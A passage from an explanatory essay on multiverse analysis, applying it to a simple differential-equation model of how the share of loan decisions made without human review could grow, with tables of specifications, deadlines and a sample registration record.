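A modeller who wanted the claim to look weak could easily defend two more forms of tightening. Regulators might raise the penalty more than proportionately as unreviewed decisions spread, as in $2.5d^2$. Or they might wait until half of all decisions go unreviewed and then triple the penalty from 0.10 to 0.30. Both forms give a penalty of 0.10 today.

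With $m=0$, the first stops $d$ at 0.24 or 0.28, depending on $c$, and the second stops it at 0.5. With $m=0.12$, $d$ falls from the start under both. None of the eight new specifications supports the claim, so 4 of 20 now support it.

A modeller with the opposite preference can drop tightening, arguing that no regulator has yet done it in this industry, and drop $m=0.12$, arguing that lenders would stop using systems that cost them so much. Both reasons sound sensible, and the claim then holds in all 4 remaining cases.

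| List | Specifications | Claim holds in | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All options | 54 | 12 | 22% |
| Without $k$ | 18 | 4 | 22% |
| Also without $c=0.05$ | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| Plus two more forms of tightening | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Without tightening and $m=0.12$ | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Every row uses the same equation. The 12 supporting specifications in the first row are four combinations of $c$, $m$ and $r$, each run at three values of $k$. The same four combinations support the claim in all the later rows, which differ from one another only in the number of failures listed.

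Adding duplicate assumptions doesn't change the condition, but leaving assumptions out can hide it. After the modeller adds the two extra forms, the claim still holds exactly when $m=0$ and institutions don't tighten. But in the list of four, nothing varies that could make the claim fail. A modeller who worked only from that list would report that $d$ always ends above 0.9, and even a careful reader couldn't tell from the results that a condition was missing.

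### Adding a deadline

The sorting was for a claim without a time limit. Suppose the claim becomes "$d$ exceeds 0.9 within 50 years", and take the fixed penalty with $m=0$ first. The ratio of unreviewed to reviewed decisions, $d/(1-d)$, then grows exponentially at a rate of $k(c-0.10)$. It has to rise from 0.25 to 9, a factor of 36, which takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 36}{k(c-0.10)}$$

years. The weakening penalty has a longer formula, but its times can go in the same table:

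| Years until $d$ exceeds 0.9 | $k=0.5$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, $c=0.15$ | 143 | 72 | 36 |
| Fixed, $c=0.20$ | 72 | 36 | 18 |
| Weakening, $c=0.15$ | 81 | 40 | 20 |
| Weakening, $c=0.20$ | 50.4 | 25 | 13 |

Under the fixed penalty, three of the six cases meet the deadline. The intensity of competition was redundant before, but it now changes the verdict for both values of $c$. The values of $c$ are no longer Type E either, because with $k=1$ one meets the deadline and the other misses it by 22 years. The modeller has to relabel both decision points for the new claim.

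Under the weakening penalty, four of the six cases qualify, and a fifth misses by about five months. That difference is too small to matter in a model this crude, so the modeller should publish the times as well as the count.

Numbers repeat in the first two rows because, under the fixed penalty, doubling $k$ has the same effect as doubling $c-0.10$, so the six specifications produce only four different paths. The two changes are still different assumptions about the industry, and they produce different paths under the weakening penalty.

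The deadline also makes the claim easier to check. Under the fixed penalty, $d$ exceeds 0.9 within 50 years only if it is growing by at least about 1.15 percentage points a year today. Researchers could measure that growth from lenders' records, even if nobody could measure $k$ directly.

### A record that a reader could audit

Readers can only check the sorting if the modeller writes it down. *The Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool (SMART) for Defining Multiverse Analyses* describes current documentation of such decisions and their rationale as variable and not always satisfactory. The preprint introduces SMART, a web form in which researchers list every decision point and option, label each option defensible or indefensible, and attach a written justification. The form then generates the combinations and lets the researcher delete some of them. It also counts how often each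 option occurs, which would help to expose padding. In the worked example, tightening occurs in 4 of the 12 specifications before the duplicates are added and in 12 of the 20 afterwards.

The form needs two changes for a model of delegation. Researchers test equivalence by running the specifications on part of their data and comparing a measure of quality, but a formal model has no data to set aside, so the modeller has to argue from the equation instead. The form also offers only the labels Type E and Type N at that stage, and it needs to add Type U because the two choices that matter most in the example are of that type.

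A one-page record for the example, with the original claim, could look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Target claim | The share of loan applications decided without effective human review, now 0.2, ends above 0.9. No time limit. This industry only. |
| Equation | $\dot d = k\,d(1-d)[c-m-r(d)]$ |
| Competition, $k$ | 0.5, 1, 2. Redundant, because it changes only the speed. Restore it if the claim gets a deadline. |
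| Cost saved, $c$ | 0.15, 0.20. Type E: both give the same verdict whatever the other choices. Source: lenders' accounts (invented). |
| Excluded value of $c$ | 0.05. Type N: the accounts rule it out. Restore it if new accounts show so small a saving. |
| Owner's loss, $m$ | 0 (borrowers bear the harm) or 0.12 (lenders bear it and notice). Type U. Losses on unreviewed loans would help to settle it. |
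| Penalty, $r(d)$ | 0.10, $0.5d$, $0.125(1-d)$. Type U. All equal 0.10 today. Enforcement records from a period when $d$ changed would help to settle it. |
| Grouped with $0.5d$ | $2.5d^2$, and a step from 0.10 to 0.30 at $d=0.5$. Same mechanism and same verdict. |
| Specifications | 54 listed, 18 without $k$, 12 without $c=0.05$. |
| Verdict | Holds in all 4 cases with $m=0$ and no tightening, and in none of the other 8. |
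| Changes that alter the verdict | A smaller $m$, weaker tightening, or competition that rewards skipping review directly. |
| Order of work | The numbers were chosen with the results in view, to make the sorting easy to follow. |

The last entry would be a serious admission in a real record. It should include who labelled the options, when they did so, and whether they had seen any results, because the safeguards against tilting depend on whether the labelling came before the results.

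Critics should fill in the same entries. *Making Uncertainty Visible* points out that anyone who reanalyses a published study has a second-mover advantage over its authors. Someone who reruns the lending model already knows that a penalty below 0.15 at every level of $d$ will make the claim hold whenever $m=0$, and can look for reasons to propose one. Those reasons may be good, but readers should be able to compare them with the modeller's.

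### What the example assumes

The three changes listed in the record show how much of the verdict depends on particular numbers and on the shape of the equation.

The owner's loss prevents the claim from holding only if it is large enough to bring the net saving, $c-m$, down to today's penalty of 0.10, although the label "owner's loss" suggests that any loss would be enough. If $m$ were 0.08 instead of 0.12, a lender that saves 0.20 would still gain by skipping review, and the claim would also hold with $c=0.20$ under the fixed and weakening penalties. The claim would then hold in 6 of 12 cases, and the two values of $c$ would no longer give the same results. A modeller who tests only two values of $m$ should therefore also report the boundary at which the claim stops holding.

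"Tightening" is similarly vague, and the condition should say that institutions don't tighten enough. To stop $d$ at or below 0.9 when $m=0$, the penalty has to rise from 0.10 to $c$ (0.15 or 0.20) by the time $d$ reaches 0.9. The form $0.5d$ would reach 0.45 by then, far more than necessary. A regulator that raised the penalty only to 0.13 would also be tightening, but $d$ would still end above 0.9.

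The most consequential assumption is the position of $k$ outside the bracket. There it can speed up a profitable change but never make an unprofitable one attractive. Competition that rewards skipping review whatever the quality of the decisions needs its own term inside the bracket, like the pressure $q$ added earlier to Huang and Vishnoi's model:

$$\dot d = k\,d(1-d)\,[c - m - r(d) + q]$$

With $q=0.08$, the claim holds in all eight cases without tightening, including the four in which lenders lose 0.12 to divergent agents. Whether it holds no longer depends on $m$, only on how institutions respond. Letting $q$ be either 0 or 0.08 gives 24 specifications, 12 of which support the claim. Competition therefore matters even though $k$ is redundant.

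Checking whether the share of unreviewed decisions is rising or falling would be an easy way to narrow the list. In the original equation, $m=0.12$ makes the bracket negative today, so the share should already be falling. If lenders' records showed it rising, all six specifications with $m=0.12$ would contradict a known fact, and the claim would hold in 4 of the remaining 6. But with $q=0.08$ the share can rise even if $m$ is 0.12, so we can't use this observation to determine the size of the loss without first knowing the form of competition. It also can't distinguish between the three penalties, which are identical today by construction.

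The example also assumes that nothing disturbs the industry. With $c=0.20$, $m=0.12$ and the weakening penalty, the unreviewed share $d$ falls from 0.2 to zero, but it would rise to 1 if it started anywhere above 0.36. If a staff shortage forced lenders to suspend review and pushed $d$ to 0.4, $d$ would keep growing after the shortage ended.

Running every combination doesn't answer these questions. Jessica Hullman cautions against treating a multiverse as a data-driven way to put off hard decisions. The 54 runs in the example show that it matters who bears the losses and how regulators respond, but they settle neither question. They can't show whether it matters what competition rewards, because that assumption is the same in every run.

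The outcome measure has the same weakness as the share of decisions reviewed in the planning office example, because a high $d$ doesn't show that people are unable to take decisions back. The equation has no term for staff, so lenders with $d$ at 0.95 that kept their loan officers count as worse off than lenders with $d$ at 0.5 that let theirs go.
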